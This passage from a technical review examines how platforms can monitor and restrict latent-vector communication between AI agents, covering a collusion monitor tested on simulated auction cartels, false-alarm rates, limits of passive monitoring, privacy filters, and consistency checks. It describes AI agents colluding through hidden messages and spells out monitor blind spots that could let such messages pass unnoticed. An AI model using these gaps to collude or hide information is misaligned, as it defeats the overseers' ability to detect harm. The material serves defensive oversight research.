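The system calculates three scores from these records. One measures how far a message is from harmless messages sent in the same context, meaning the same prompt, objective and version of the task. Let $x$ be a vector of $m$ numbers that joins the sender's message to a matching state from the receiver. For each number $x_j$, the system knows the average $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ among harmless messages in that context. It works out how many standard deviations $d_j$ each number is from its average, and then takes the mean of the squares:

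$$d_j=\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},\qquad S_1=\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_m^2}{m}$$

The system treats any standard deviation below one millionth as one millionth, to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a vector has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The vector (0.5, −1) then scores 0.625 and (3, −2) scores 6.5. Ordinary traffic scores about 1 on average.

The formula treats each number separately, so it can miss unusual combinations. If the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together in harmless traffic, (2, 2) is fairly ordinary and (2, −2) is very strange, but both score 4. A harmless message can also score high just because its task is rare. When the system has few harmless examples for a context, it compares the message with harmless traffic in general, which may look quite different.

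### How far a message moves the receiver

The influence score compares the receiver's choice with the choice it would have made without the message. The receiver gives each possible action $a$ a score $s(a)$, and the system converts these into probabilities:

$$p(a\mid\ell)=\frac{\exp s(a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp s(a')}$$

Here $\ell$ is the message. For comparison, the system looks for a decision by the same agents in the same situation in which the platform blocked the message. If there isn't one, it uses a decision made after a neutral message, or failing that, one made by agents acting independently. Call the probabilities in that comparison $q$. When the actions are numbers and lower ones are more harmful, as in an auction where buyers conspire to keep prices down, the score is

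$$S_2=\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_q[a]-\mathbb{E}_p[a]\big)+5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the fall in the average bid, or zero if the average doesn't fall. The second term responds to any change in the probabilities.

Suppose a bidder can offer 10, 20 or 30 credits. With the message blocked, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for an average bid of 23. A message changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which lowers the average to 15. The divergence is

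$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.498$$

and the influence score is $8+5\times0.498\approx10.49$. Other messages might have these effects:

| Effect of the message | Probability of 10, 20, 30 | Average bid | Fall in average | KL divergence | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the bid | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 15 | 8 | 0.498 | 10.49 |
| Leaves the average unchanged | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 23 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.61 |
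| Raises the bid | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 26 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.43 |

Without the KL term, a message that changed the probabilities but not the average would score zero. The balance between the terms depends on the units. If the bidders counted in hundredths of a credit, the fall of 8 would become 800 and the KL term would hardly matter, so a platform would have to choose the weight again for each kind of task. It would also have to decide what counts as harm. For actions with no natural order, Kaur and colleagues suggest using the probability of a set of actions the platform has marked as harmful.

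A high influence score doesn't prove bad intent. An honest warning that the item is damaged could lower a bid as much as a conspirator's message would. Agents exchange messages to influence each other, so in most systems a useful message should have some effect.

The choice of comparison matters even more when the adapter itself is the problem. In Huzaifa and colleagues' two-agent system, comparing a message with a blocked one would show that the trained adapter made refusals less likely. Comparing it with a harmless message from the same adapter might not, because the adapter may push the receiver towards answering in both cases. The unusualness score could also miss this effect, which would be present in all the harmless traffic used to fit the monitor.

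### Adding features and combining the scores

The third score uses a sparse autoencoder trained on harmless messages, which describes each one with at most 16 active features. Call the set of active features $A(x)$, the reconstruction $\hat x$, the set of features active in at least one harmless training message $\mathcal F$, and the share of those messages in which feature $j$ was active $\hat p(j)$:

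$$S_3(x)=\frac{1}{m}\|x-\hat x\|^2+|A(x)\setminus\mathcal F|+\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j\in A(x)}-\log\hat p(j)$$

The score rises if the autoencoder reconstructs the message badly, if the message has features that no harmless training message had, or if its active features are rare. For example, if 15 active features each occur in half of harmless messages and a 16th occurs in 1% of them, the last term is about 0.94. A new feature would add 1 to the middle term and increase the last term.

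Kaur and colleagues intend this score to help people interpret an alarm and don't use it as a detector by itself. They report how well the score detects collusion but don't name the concepts behind any of the features, so it is unclear how much an investigator would learn from them.

Each score $S_i$ has a threshold $T_i$, set so that 95 per cent of harmless messages fall below it. The main version of the monitor applies the scores in order. A message has to exceed the unusualness threshold before its influence counts, and the influence threshold before its features count. A message that gets further always ranks above one that stopped earlier. An alternative version has no gates and adds the scores together:

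$$S_{\text{cont}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log\left(1+\frac{S_i}{T_i}\right)$$

Gates can work much better than any single score if the scores make different mistakes. For example, a harmless message about a rare item may look unusual without changing the bid, while an ordinary valuation may change it. Each would mislead one score, but neither would pass both gates.

### The auction experiment

Kaur and colleagues tested the monitor in NandaTown, an open-source simulator of markets run by AI agents. An auctioneer announces an item and a base price, the bidders choose among possible bids, and the highest bid wins. Some bidders belong to a cartel that tries to keep prices low. The researchers compared six conditions:

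| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Independent | Bidders have no cartel and send no latent messages |
| Neutral message | Bidders send ordinary latent messages |
| Text collusion | The cartel's intent appears in public text, and the latent message is neutral |
| Latent collusion | A planted signal takes the place of the sender's latent message |
| Neutral replacement | A neutral message from the same partner takes the place of the planted signal |
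| Blocked message | The cartel still wants low bids, but the platform delivers no latent message |

The agents used Qwen3-0.6B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B or Phi-4-mini. A bid counted as low if it was no more than five credits above the base price. When both agents used the same model, the planted signal raised the share of low bids by 17 percentage points for Vicuna and by 56 to 63 points for the other three models, compared with independent bidding. Revenue fell by only 0.6 credits with Vicuna and by 11 to 12 with the others.

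When the agents had different models, an adapter translated the messages. The researchers tried ridge regression, Procrustes and a small neural network with a bottleneck of 32 numbers, and fitted each to matched pairs of states from harmless interactions.

They measured detection with the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. (The "receiver" in the name comes from radar and has nothing to do with agents.) The AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

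$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(S^+=S^-)$$

Here $S^+$ is the score of the harmful case and $S^-$ the score of the harmless one. If two harmful messages score 9 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 1, the harmful message scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | Same model | Different model families |
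|---|---|---|
| All three with gates | 0.993 | 0.854 |
| All three added together | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| Unusualness alone | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Influence alone | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Sparse autoencoder alone | 0.781 | 0.629 |

The figures for different families are averages over 12 combinations of sender and receiver, each with three adapters. The choice of adapter hardly mattered, as the averages for the monitor with gates ranged from 0.851 to 0.857. Looking for unusual messages worked poorly by itself, ranking a harmless case above a harmful one about 37 per cent of the time, but adding the influence test and the gates helped a great deal.

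Part of the drop between matched and mixed models could have occurred because the adapters lost some of the planted signal. The receivers would then have colluded less, leaving the monitor with less to detect. Kaur and colleagues report how the signal changed bids only for matched models, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. With Vicuna, the monitor reached 0.994 even though the signal barely affected revenue, so a high detection score doesn't mean the monitor has found serious harm.

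### How far the auction results carry

The attack was easier to detect than one agents might develop themselves. The researchers prepared one fixed signal to make low bids more likely, and told the receiver to expect a private message and infer the strategy behind it. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether agents would develop such a code on their own. A signal that varied, or that affected behaviour only much later, might be harder to link to an action.

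The table also counts both text collusion and latent collusion as harmful. In text collusion the latent message was neutral, so the figures don't measure only how well the monitor detects harmful latent messages. The monitor could hardly have scored 0.993 without also ranking the text cases as highly unusual, so it may have been responding partly to how the cartel's instructions or public text changed the receiver's state.

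The monitor had another advantage during the test because it could use the matching blocked and neutral versions of each decision, which the researchers had already run. A platform can create a blocked version by rerunning the receiver without the message. It is harder to know what a sender would have written without a harmful aim, especially when that aim comes from the sender's own instructions.

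A separate test with 25 to 100 Qwen3-0.6B bidders counted only latent collusion as harmful. The monitor with gates scored between 0.917 and 1.000. The influence score alone scored 1.000 in all eight settings, and unusualness alone scored between 0.500 and 0.667. In this test, then, adding gates never improved on the influence score alone and sometimes made detection slightly worse. But under the system's rules, the best comparison for a blocked decision is another blocked decision, apparently the same one. If so, the blocked cases, which counted as harmless, automatically had an influence score of zero.

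Kaur and colleagues also estimate the monitor's workload. With 100 bidders there are 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs, but the monitor inspected at most 20 messages, or 0.2 per cent of that number. The workload was small because only pairs of cartel members were scheduled to exchange messages. A real platform wouldn't know who belonged to a cartel, so it would have to check a much larger share of the traffic.

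All the adapters were fitted to match, which gives the monitor a fairly stable baseline. Nobody has tested the monitor on an adapter trained end to end, where the platform might have to collect new harmless examples and set the thresholds again after every retraining.

### False alarms

If 5 per cent of harmless messages exceed the monitor's threshold, 10,000 harmless messages will produce 500 false alarms. If the traffic also included ten harmful messages and the monitor caught them all, only 10 of the 510 alarms, or about 2 per cent, would be real.

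How much the gates reduce this number depends on whether the scores are wrong about the same messages. If their errors were independent, the influence test would cut the 500 alarms to 25, and the feature test would cut those to about one. If the same 500 harmless messages exceeded all three thresholds, the gates would remove none. Kaur and colleagues report the AUROC but not the number of alarms at their thresholds, so the actual figure for their monitor is unknown.

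False alarms also accumulate within a task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the probability of at least one false alarm during a harmless task with $n$ independent messages:

$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

If each harmless message has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, and alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent over ten messages and 64 per cent over twenty. To keep that chance at 5 per cent over ten messages, the platform would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent per message. Alarms aren't always independent, though. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when an agent leaks information. With a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of harmless calls, 59 per cent of episodes had at least one flag, compared with the 69 per cent that independence would predict. Of the calls the probe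 flagged, 24 per cent were real leaks. An operator who sends each flagged call to a reviewer might accept this, but one who stops the agent at every flag would interrupt most episodes.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail at a strict threshold. Suppose 94 of 100 harmless messages score below every harmful one, and the other six score above every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that allows at most five false alarms has to be above every harmful message's score, so the monitor catches no harmful messages.

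Gao found a similar result when testing whether a monitor could predict, from an agent's internal states, that the agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent. On two other tasks, monitors that combined internal states with the text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64 and 72 per cent of harmful cases at such a threshold. All of these monitors were tested on single agents, not adapters, but a monitor on an adapter could also have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful cases when false alarms are kept low.

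The threshold also requires enough data. Suppose the operator takes $m$ independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The probability that more than 5 per cent of future harmless cases will exceed it is at most $0.95^m$. To get this probability below 5 per cent, the operator needs

$$m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95}\approx58.4$$

or 59 harmless cases. They have to be independent, so 59 messages from one conversation wouldn't be enough. In Kaur and colleagues' test with many bidders, the monitor had only one neutral decision to learn from in the smallest market and at most 19 in the largest. A score that ranks cases well after so little training is encouraging, but that is far too little data to guarantee a false alarm rate.

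Even with enough data, the threshold is reliable only if future traffic resembles the examples used to set it. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to limit the false alarm rate to 10 per cent gave rates of 19 to 20 per cent on new tasks. A platform that adds a new type of agent would need to recheck its thresholds.

### The cost of rerunning receivers

The unusualness score takes little extra computation because the states already exist. The influence score requires running the receiver at least once more for each message, with that message removed. Applying the unusualness test first would cut the extra runs for 10,000 harmless messages from 10,000 to about 500, but a harmful message that looks ordinary would never reach the influence test.

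A platform could partly make up for this by also testing a random 1 per cent of ordinary-looking messages, which adds about 95 runs. Any one harmful message would probably go untested, but if a sender sent 100 similar ones, the chance of testing at least one would be about 63 per cent.

Some questions need more than one comparison. The message-swapping audit in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* used seven receiver runs per question, four of them with messages from other questions. Only one of the seven runs would happen anyway. As a rough guide to the cost, assume 3.3 seconds per run, the average time per question in Huzaifa and colleagues' expert system:

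| Messages tested | Extra runs per message | Extra runs in total | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 unusual ones | 1 | 500 | 28 minutes |
| 500 unusual ones | 6 | 3,000 | 2.8 hours |
| All 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 9.2 hours |
| All 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 55 hours |

The 3.3 seconds cover the whole system, so rerunning only the final agent should be faster, and a platform can do many runs at once. To prevent harm, the influence test would still have to finish before the receiver acts. If it finishes later, it can only help investigate what happened. The platform also has to run the tests in a copy of the environment, or an agent might make the same purchase twice.

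A message's influence is easy to measure with auction bidders because the receiver only has to score a short list of bids. When the receiver writes a long answer, there are too many possible answers to compare, so the audit measured how much a message changes the probabilities of the receiver's first token, or of each token in a fixed answer. For a baseline, it repeated identical runs and measured how much the results varied.

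How much a message changes the first token is a poor guide to its effect on the task. On MATH-500 mathematics problems, some messages that barely changed the first token still improved accuracy, while on easier tests some large changes brought no improvement. A platform that used only this quick check could miss influential messages and flag unimportant ones.

Once a platform has found an influential message, further runs can locate the part responsible, even if nobody can read it. The investigator starts with a message from another question and restores selected parts of the suspicious one, such as a few positions or layers. The audit calculates the share of the effect that returns:

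$$\frac{L_{\text{restored}}-L_{\text{other}}}{L_{\text{suspicious}}-L_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $L$ measures how strongly the receiver favours one answer over another. Suppose $L$ is 1 with the other message, 5 with the suspicious one, and 4 when the suspicious message's first ten positions are restored into the other message. Those positions then account for three quarters of the effect, and a reader could focus on them instead of describing the entire message.

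### What passive monitoring can certify

Better detectors can reduce the errors of an unusualness score, but even with unlimited traffic, a normal-looking distribution of messages doesn't show that the messages are independent of the sender's private information. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* for a passive monitor, which watches messages without changing them and doesn't know the private information behind each one.

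Suppose it rains on half of all days and a colleague carries an umbrella on half of them. Those totals are the same whether the colleague follows the weather forecast or tosses a coin. To tell the difference, an observer has to know, for each day, whether it rained and whether the colleague had the umbrella.

Similarly, let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that the sender has private information $s$, and $Q(z\mid s)$ the probability that it then sends message $z$. A passive monitor can learn only the total

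$$\bar Q(z)=\sum_s\mu(s)\,Q(z\mid s)$$

Many different relationships between $s$ and $z$ give the same total. The messages could reveal anywhere from no information up to a maximum that depends on the two distributions, unless the private information or the message never varies. Watching the receiver's actions doesn't help if the receiver always responds to a given message the same way, because the actions then depend only on the message. Pandey and colleagues prove that the uncertainty generally remains even if the monitor knows the true task behind each message and the receiver does the task perfectly.

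The proof assumes the monitor already knows the exact distribution of messages, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. It covers a single round of communication and lets the sender use any rule for choosing messages, whereas a real adapter may be able to implement only some of those rules. The proof therefore shows that ordinary-looking traffic can't rule out a leak, but not that agents leak information in practice. In an experiment with text messages from a small Qwen model, Pandey and colleagues also found that general-purpose monitors did no better than chance (AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.50) at detecting a sender whose messages revealed a private fact.

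An auditor needs trusted records of the private information behind each message, or the ability to run the actual sender on chosen inputs. An auditor who knows exactly how the private information and the messages are related can calculate how much the messages alone reveal. Pandey and colleagues note that even this calculation wouldn't show what a receiver could learn if it shared a secret key with the sender.

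Verifiable Latent Alignments goes beyond passive monitoring by recording the sender's hidden state and rerunning the receiver. Its influence score measures whether a message changes the receiver's choice, but doesn't identify which private fact caused the change. To identify that fact, the platform would also need to save the sender's full input, including any files it had read. It could then change one fact, such as a patient's diagnosis, rerun the sender and compare the messages.

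A difference between two latent messages would prove little by itself, because a hidden state can depend on everything the model has read so far, and changing almost any fact is likely to change the numbers slightly. The auditor can learn more by giving the receiver each message in turn, with everything else the same, and comparing its choices. If the choices differ by more than they do between identical runs, the private fact is affecting the receiver through the adapter. If they don't, the auditor has ruled out an effect only for that fact and that task.

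## Filtering and replacing what passes through

An overseer who finds that a private fact is affecting the receiver will want to block it. The adapter is a natural place to do this because it already rewrites every message. A platform can train a filter to remove certain information, replace individual messages that look suspicious, or limit the size and format of all messages.

### A filter for private information

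Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's record and sends its KV cache to an agent that books appointments. The booking agent needs only the clinic and the urgency, but the cache reflects the whole record. Translating the cache for a different model doesn't solve this, since *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) reports that prompts can still be recovered afterward.

Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, trained a filter against a decoder, a second network that learns to recover the private input from the message. The decoder's loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$, is low when it gives the true private input $s$ a high probability:

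$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(m)=-\log p(s\mid m)$$

Here $m$ is the filtered message. The two networks train on one objective in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\text{filter}}\;\max_{\text{decoder}}\;\big[\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(m)-\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(m)\big]$$

Training the decoder lowers $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$, which raises the value in the brackets. Training the filter lowers that value by keeping the task loss low and the decoder's loss high. The weight $\beta$ sets how much privacy counts. (The paper's main equation has a plus sign before $\beta$, but its description and its training procedure both imply a minus.)

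Suppose there are four possible diagnoses and the decoder gives the right one a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. If the filter reduces that probability to chance level, 0.25, the decoder's loss rises to 1.386. With $\beta=0.5$, this increase subtracts 0.64 from the filter's loss, so the filter's loss falls overall as long as the task loss rises by less than 0.64.

The filter and the decoder take turns training, because a filter can defeat a fixed decoder without removing any information. If the filter swapped the patterns for asthma and diabetes, a fixed decoder would be wrong every time, but a decoder that kept training would soon learn the swap.

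Asif and colleagues tested the filter on PrivacyLens and AgentLeak, two sets of tasks that involve private information. A judge model decided whether the decoder's reconstruction meant the same as the true private input. These are the results for chains of three or four Qwen3-4B agents:

| Protection | PrivacyLens: private inputs recovered | PrivacyLens: task score | AgentLeak: private inputs recovered | AgentLeak: task score |
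|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 0.720 | 88.0% | 0.640 |
| Agents trained to protect privacy in their outputs | 84.5% | 0.700 | 79.0% | 0.531 |
| Random noise added to the cache | 33.2% | 0.420 | 41.3% | 0.330 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 0.710 | 25.9% | 0.629 |

Training agents to be discreet in what they write did little to protect what they sent, and adding noise removed useful information along with private information. LCGuard lowered the task score by only about 0.01. Helpfulness, a rating of how complete and useful the answers were, fell more, from 0.780 to 0.710 on PrivacyLens. The system was still 3.6 times as fast as text with the filter, compared with 4.1 times without it. All the agents in a system ran on the same model, and Asif and colleagues leave connecting different models to future work.

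### How far to trust the filter

A low recovery rate may mean only that the decoder was weak. Asif and colleagues also tried decoders of different sizes, using a smaller $\beta$ than in the main tests. A small two-layer network recovered 28.5 per cent of the private inputs, a two-layer transformer 32.0 per cent and a four-layer transformer 36.5 per cent, while the system's task score stayed the same. Without a filter, the recovery rate was 87.1 per cent. The filter therefore kept most of its effect, but the recovery rate was still rising at the largest decoder size tested. It is unclear from the paper whether they trained these decoders from scratch against a finished filter, which would be the fairest test of how well the filter works against decoders not used in its training.

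Even the largest decoder was far smaller than a language model. In Cheng and colleagues' audit, Qwen3-8B could read invented facts from a copy's cache, so an operator could test the filter by asking the receiving model for the patient's diagnosis.

The filter's design gives another reason to test it further. It changes each key $K$ as follows, and does the same for values:

$$K'=K+W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{norm}(K)\big)$$

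The matrix $W_1$ shrinks the key to a quarter of its size, $\sigma$ is a simple curved function, and $W_2$ expands the result to full size. The filter then adds this correction to the original key. The narrow middle limits only the correction, although Asif and colleagues suggest that it limits how much private detail gets through. If a key had four numbers, the middle would hold one, so every correction would lie along a single line. If that line were the first axis, the other three numbers would pass through unchanged.

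In general, at least three quarters of the directions in each key and value pass through unchanged. The filter can still work if most of the private information lies in the rest. A new decoder that reads only the unchanged directions would show whether it does.

The results also call for some caution. For Qwen3-8B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the paper reports the same recovery rates and helpfulness scores on PrivacyLens as on AgentLeak for all five methods it compares, to three decimal places. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so some of them may be copying errors. The Qwen3-4B figures differ between the two benchmarks. Asif and colleagues also say they trained on the same dataset splits they used for evaluation, although they describe testing the decoders on held-out data.

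### When a filter blocks the overseer too

An outsider's decoder and an overseer's reader both extract information from a message about what the sender knew. The filter's objective doesn't distinguish between them, so a filter trained to defeat the decoder may also defeat the reader. This is an inference, since Asif and colleagues didn't test an overseer's reader on filtered messages.

The conflict is sharpest when the overseer needs the information the filter is meant to hide. Asif and colleagues count retrieved documents and intermediate outputs among the private inputs. If an agent acted on a misleading document, an investigator would want to know what the document said. A reader that detects something else, such as whether a message concerns a payment, might work as well as it did without the filter.

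Training rewards the filter for removing a fact, but also for leaving it in a form that the decoder misses and the receiver might still use. A reader that finds nothing is therefore correct only if the filter removed the fact. The test with different decoders hints that some facts are hidden this way. If all three faced the same filter, at least 8 per cent of the private inputs were still in the messages in a form the smallest decoder couldn't read. Training against a decoder creates the same pressure to hide information as training an adapter with a penalty from a monitor.

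The overseer can keep an unfiltered copy of each message. The filter can't add information about the sender's text, so the copy reveals at least as much about that text as the filtered message does. When one platform runs all the agents, keeping these copies resolves most of the conflict. The overseer reads the copy to find out what the sender knew, and tests the filtered message to find out what affects the receiver.

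The reply is weaker in two cases. An archive of unfiltered messages contains everything the filter was supposed to protect, so a single break-in could undo the benefit. When the sender belongs to another company, that company may run the filter to keep the platform from ever seeing the original. The sender's company could then keep the original itself and put a digest of it in the signed message, so that an investigator who later obtained the copy could confirm it was the right one.

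Some platforms may not need a filter. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message in transit and doesn't change what the receiver gets. A filter is useful mainly when the receiver, or someone with access to its memory, shouldn't have the information.

### Replacing suspicious messages

A platform can also replace only the few messages that look harmful. Kaur and colleagues tested this in the same simulated auctions they used to test their monitor.

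The platform's options depend on its access to the agents. With access to a receiver's internals, it can replace the incoming message with a neutral one from the same partner. With access to a sender's internals, it can rerun the sender under neutral instructions and use the new bid and message. If another company hosts the agent, the platform may only be able to add a written instruction to act independently and ignore suspicious private messages.

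Kaur and colleagues measured success in two ways. One was the fall in the share of low bids by cartel members. The other was how far the receivers' bidding returned to normal, which they calculated as

$$R=1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{after}}}{\bar D_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the receivers' bid probabilities and those in a neutral run. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If $\bar D$ is 0.40 before the intervention and 0.12 after, the recovery is 70 per cent.

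| Intervention on cartel members | Fall in low bids, percentage points | Recovery of normal bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 2.0 | 12.4% |
| Neutral replacement for a quarter, instructions for the rest | 16.2 | 34.7% |
| Neutral replacement for half, instructions for the rest | 28.3 | 70.1% |
| Neutral replacement for three quarters, instructions for the rest | 39.0 | 93.0% |
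| Neutral replacement for all | 47.3 | 100% |
| One general instruction to every agent | 29.5 | 2.9% |

With full access, the platform uses the same neutral runs that define normal bidding in the formula, so the divergence afterwards is zero whatever the original message contained. The 100 per cent figure therefore isn't evidence that replacement removes all influence, and Kaur and colleagues call it a sanity check.

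The partial figures show that wider access helps, but they depend on having a perfect neutral version of each decision. Recovery rose faster than the share of agents with replacements, perhaps because treating either agent in a pair also cleans up the message between them. If the platform picked half the agents at random, it would reach at least one agent in about 75 per cent of pairs.

The general instruction reduced low bids more than replacement for half the cartel did, but bidding hardly returned to normal. The agents apparently stopped bidding low without going back to the bids they would otherwise have made. An overseer who counted only low bids would have missed this.

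These tests are small, and each figure averages only eight markets, with one run and two items in each. All the bidders used Qwen3-0.6B, so no adapter translated their messages. The researchers also knew which agents were in the cartel and chose which of them to treat, whereas a real platform would have to rely on its monitor and would sometimes replace harmless messages.

Such mistakes could be harmful, because in Gazzaev and colleagues' study the receiver did worse with misleading messages than with no message. A neutral message must therefore not mislead, and sending nothing may be safer when the receiver can work alone. Replacement also can't fix an adapter that adds the same harmful push to every message, because it would add that push to the neutral message too. The operator has to retrain such an adapter.

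### Fewer or coarser numbers

A limit on every message does not depend on a monitor, and the simplest limit is to send less. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces SelectKV, which passes on the cache an agent inherited but only selected parts of what the agent could add. Performance on reasoning, knowledge and programming benchmarks stayed largely the same.

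Sending less of the cache may do more harm when the sender has facts the receiver lacks, as Cheng and colleagues found when they sent only some layers. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which trained adapters between different model families, argues for preserving as much of the cache as possible so that each agent can share what only it has observed. Its authors acknowledge that such caches take up more memory than text.

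Using fewer bits for each number reduces performance only slightly. Liu describes one method that compresses caches five- to sixfold with negligible loss of accuracy. Another system stores an agent's own cache at four bits per number, which changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between −0.7 and +3.0 per cent. But lower precision does little to restrict what can pass through. At four bits per number, the 80 states that Huzaifa and colleagues' adapter delivers would still take up 655,360 bits, more than 470 times the limit for eighty tokens.

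A much stricter limit is to allow only a fixed list of messages. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), agents chose each message from 16 learned codes. Each message could carry at most four bits, and the average was 3.1. Even at four bits each, sending a 25-token plan of 430 bits would take 108 messages, so an overseer would have many chances to notice something odd.

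The codes also had recognisable uses. One group mostly reported targets, and others concerned obstacles, requests for coordination and status updates. An overseer could keep a short dictionary of them, although agents could still use a code for something other than its usual meaning. These were small agents trained by reinforcement learning, not language models, so it's unclear how much worse language model agents would perform under such a limit.

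### A sparse code

One advantage of sparse codes is that they have been tested on a learned adapter between different models. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* applied a sparse code to Vision Wormhole, connecting a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the LFM family. With four active features per position, each message shrank from 2,052 to 16 kilobytes.

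Average accuracy on seven benchmarks barely changed, from 49.85 to 49.77 per cent, but some individual scores changed more. Accuracy on one programming benchmark fell from 39.6 to 36.0 per cent, and accuracy on easy science questions rose from 75.5 to 79.0 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A sparse code passes only what the receiver can rebuild from the listed features. Only 50 of the 4,096 features were ever active, so an overseer could plausibly study them one by one. But the paper didn't label them or test whether changing one alters the receiver's answers. It also warns that the small number might come from how the autoencoder was trained.

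The sparse code may account for little of the reduction in size. According to Vision Wormhole's documentation, only 18 of the 1,026 positions contain most of the message's meaning. Sending just those at 16 bits per number would take 18 kilobytes, almost as little as the sparse version.

Combining the two could make the limit much tighter. If a message had 18 positions with four features each, and each feature took 12 bits to name and 16 for its strength, the message would use 2,016 bits, about the maximum for 117 tokens. Nobody has yet checked whether the receiver could work from those positions alone, and 2,016 bits is still enough for several short plans. The overseer would at least have only 72 named quantities to examine.

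### A text message beside the latent one

Instead of restricting the latent message, a platform can require text alongside it. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, trained agents to put their reasoning into six latent vectors and their conclusion into a short text answer. Three copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model then debated questions over two rounds. These are averages over eight sets of questions, with training on the same data in each case:

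| What the agents sent | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.47 |
| Latent vectors only, until the final round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.70 |
| Latent vectors and a short text answer | 57.8% | 72 | 1.47 |

The mixed version scored 0.6 points lower than text and took about a quarter of the time. Up to a point, adding noise to the latent vectors hardly affected accuracy. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the text, which still gave each agent's answer. They also connected a Llama and a Qwen model through small adapters and report that the two communicated effectively, though the researchers trained the models as well as the adapters.

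An overseer reading the log from such a system sees each agent's conclusion but not its reasons. The log might show, for example, that an agent recommended a payment but not why. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the latent part remains opaque. Overseers cannot use the text to rule out anything in that part unless someone checks that the two agree.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, built such a check. The platform turns the sender's public statement $c$ into $k$ factual questions $q_i$, each with an expected answer $a_i$. A small trained reader then estimates the probability of each expected answer from a compressed version $f(m)$ of the latent message, and the platform averages the logarithms:

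$$\Gamma(m,c)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p\big(a_i\mid f(m),q_i\big)$$

Suppose a statement implies three facts. If the reader gives the expected answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the score is −0.13. If it gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −1.34, which suggests that the message and the statement disagree. A platform with 99 harmless messages can limit false alarms to 5 per cent by setting the threshold at their fifth-lowest score, but only if future harmless messages resemble those 99.

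At that setting, the check caught 93.1 per cent of cases in which the researchers had substituted a different message. The data were artificial and both agents used Qwen3-4B, so the result doesn't cover translated messages. The check is still a step towards linking text and latent messages by meaning, which a signature can't do.

The check finds contradictions but not additions. It asks only about facts in the public statement, so a message that agreed with the statement and also contained a private plan could pass. The compression creates another blind spot. For each of four layers, the reader averages groups of keys and values and multiplies the result by a matrix $P$, which reduces 2,048 numbers to 512. If a message changes by the same amount $d$ at every position and $Pd=0$, then

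$$f(m+d)=f(m)$$

The reader can't detect such a change, however large, although the receiver might respond to it. At least 1,536 directions per layer have this property, and the reader doesn't look at the other 32 layers at all. Wang and colleagues point out this limit. Giving the receiver only the compressed version would remove it, since the receiver would get nothing the reader can't see, but the receiver might then perform much worse.

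A platform can also keep the full text and add latent information to it. In *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (Tang, Su and colleagues, 2025), the sender wrote normally while the system recorded how the sender's hidden state changed from one token to the next. As the receiver read each token, the system added the matching change to the receiver's hidden state at one to three layers. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B debating college mathematics answered 44.3 per cent of questions correctly with this method and 36.2 per cent with text alone. When the agents had different documents, the same model gained only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

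This method gives up the speed of latent messages and uses more bandwidth than text. In return, the overseer can read everything the sender wrote, and if a message looks suspicious, the platform can simply remove the latent part and lose only the extra accuracy. The text still isn't a full record of what influenced the receiver, as the eight-point difference in mathematics shows, but the platform can measure the latent part's effect by running the receiver again with the text alone.

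### Text for high-stakes steps

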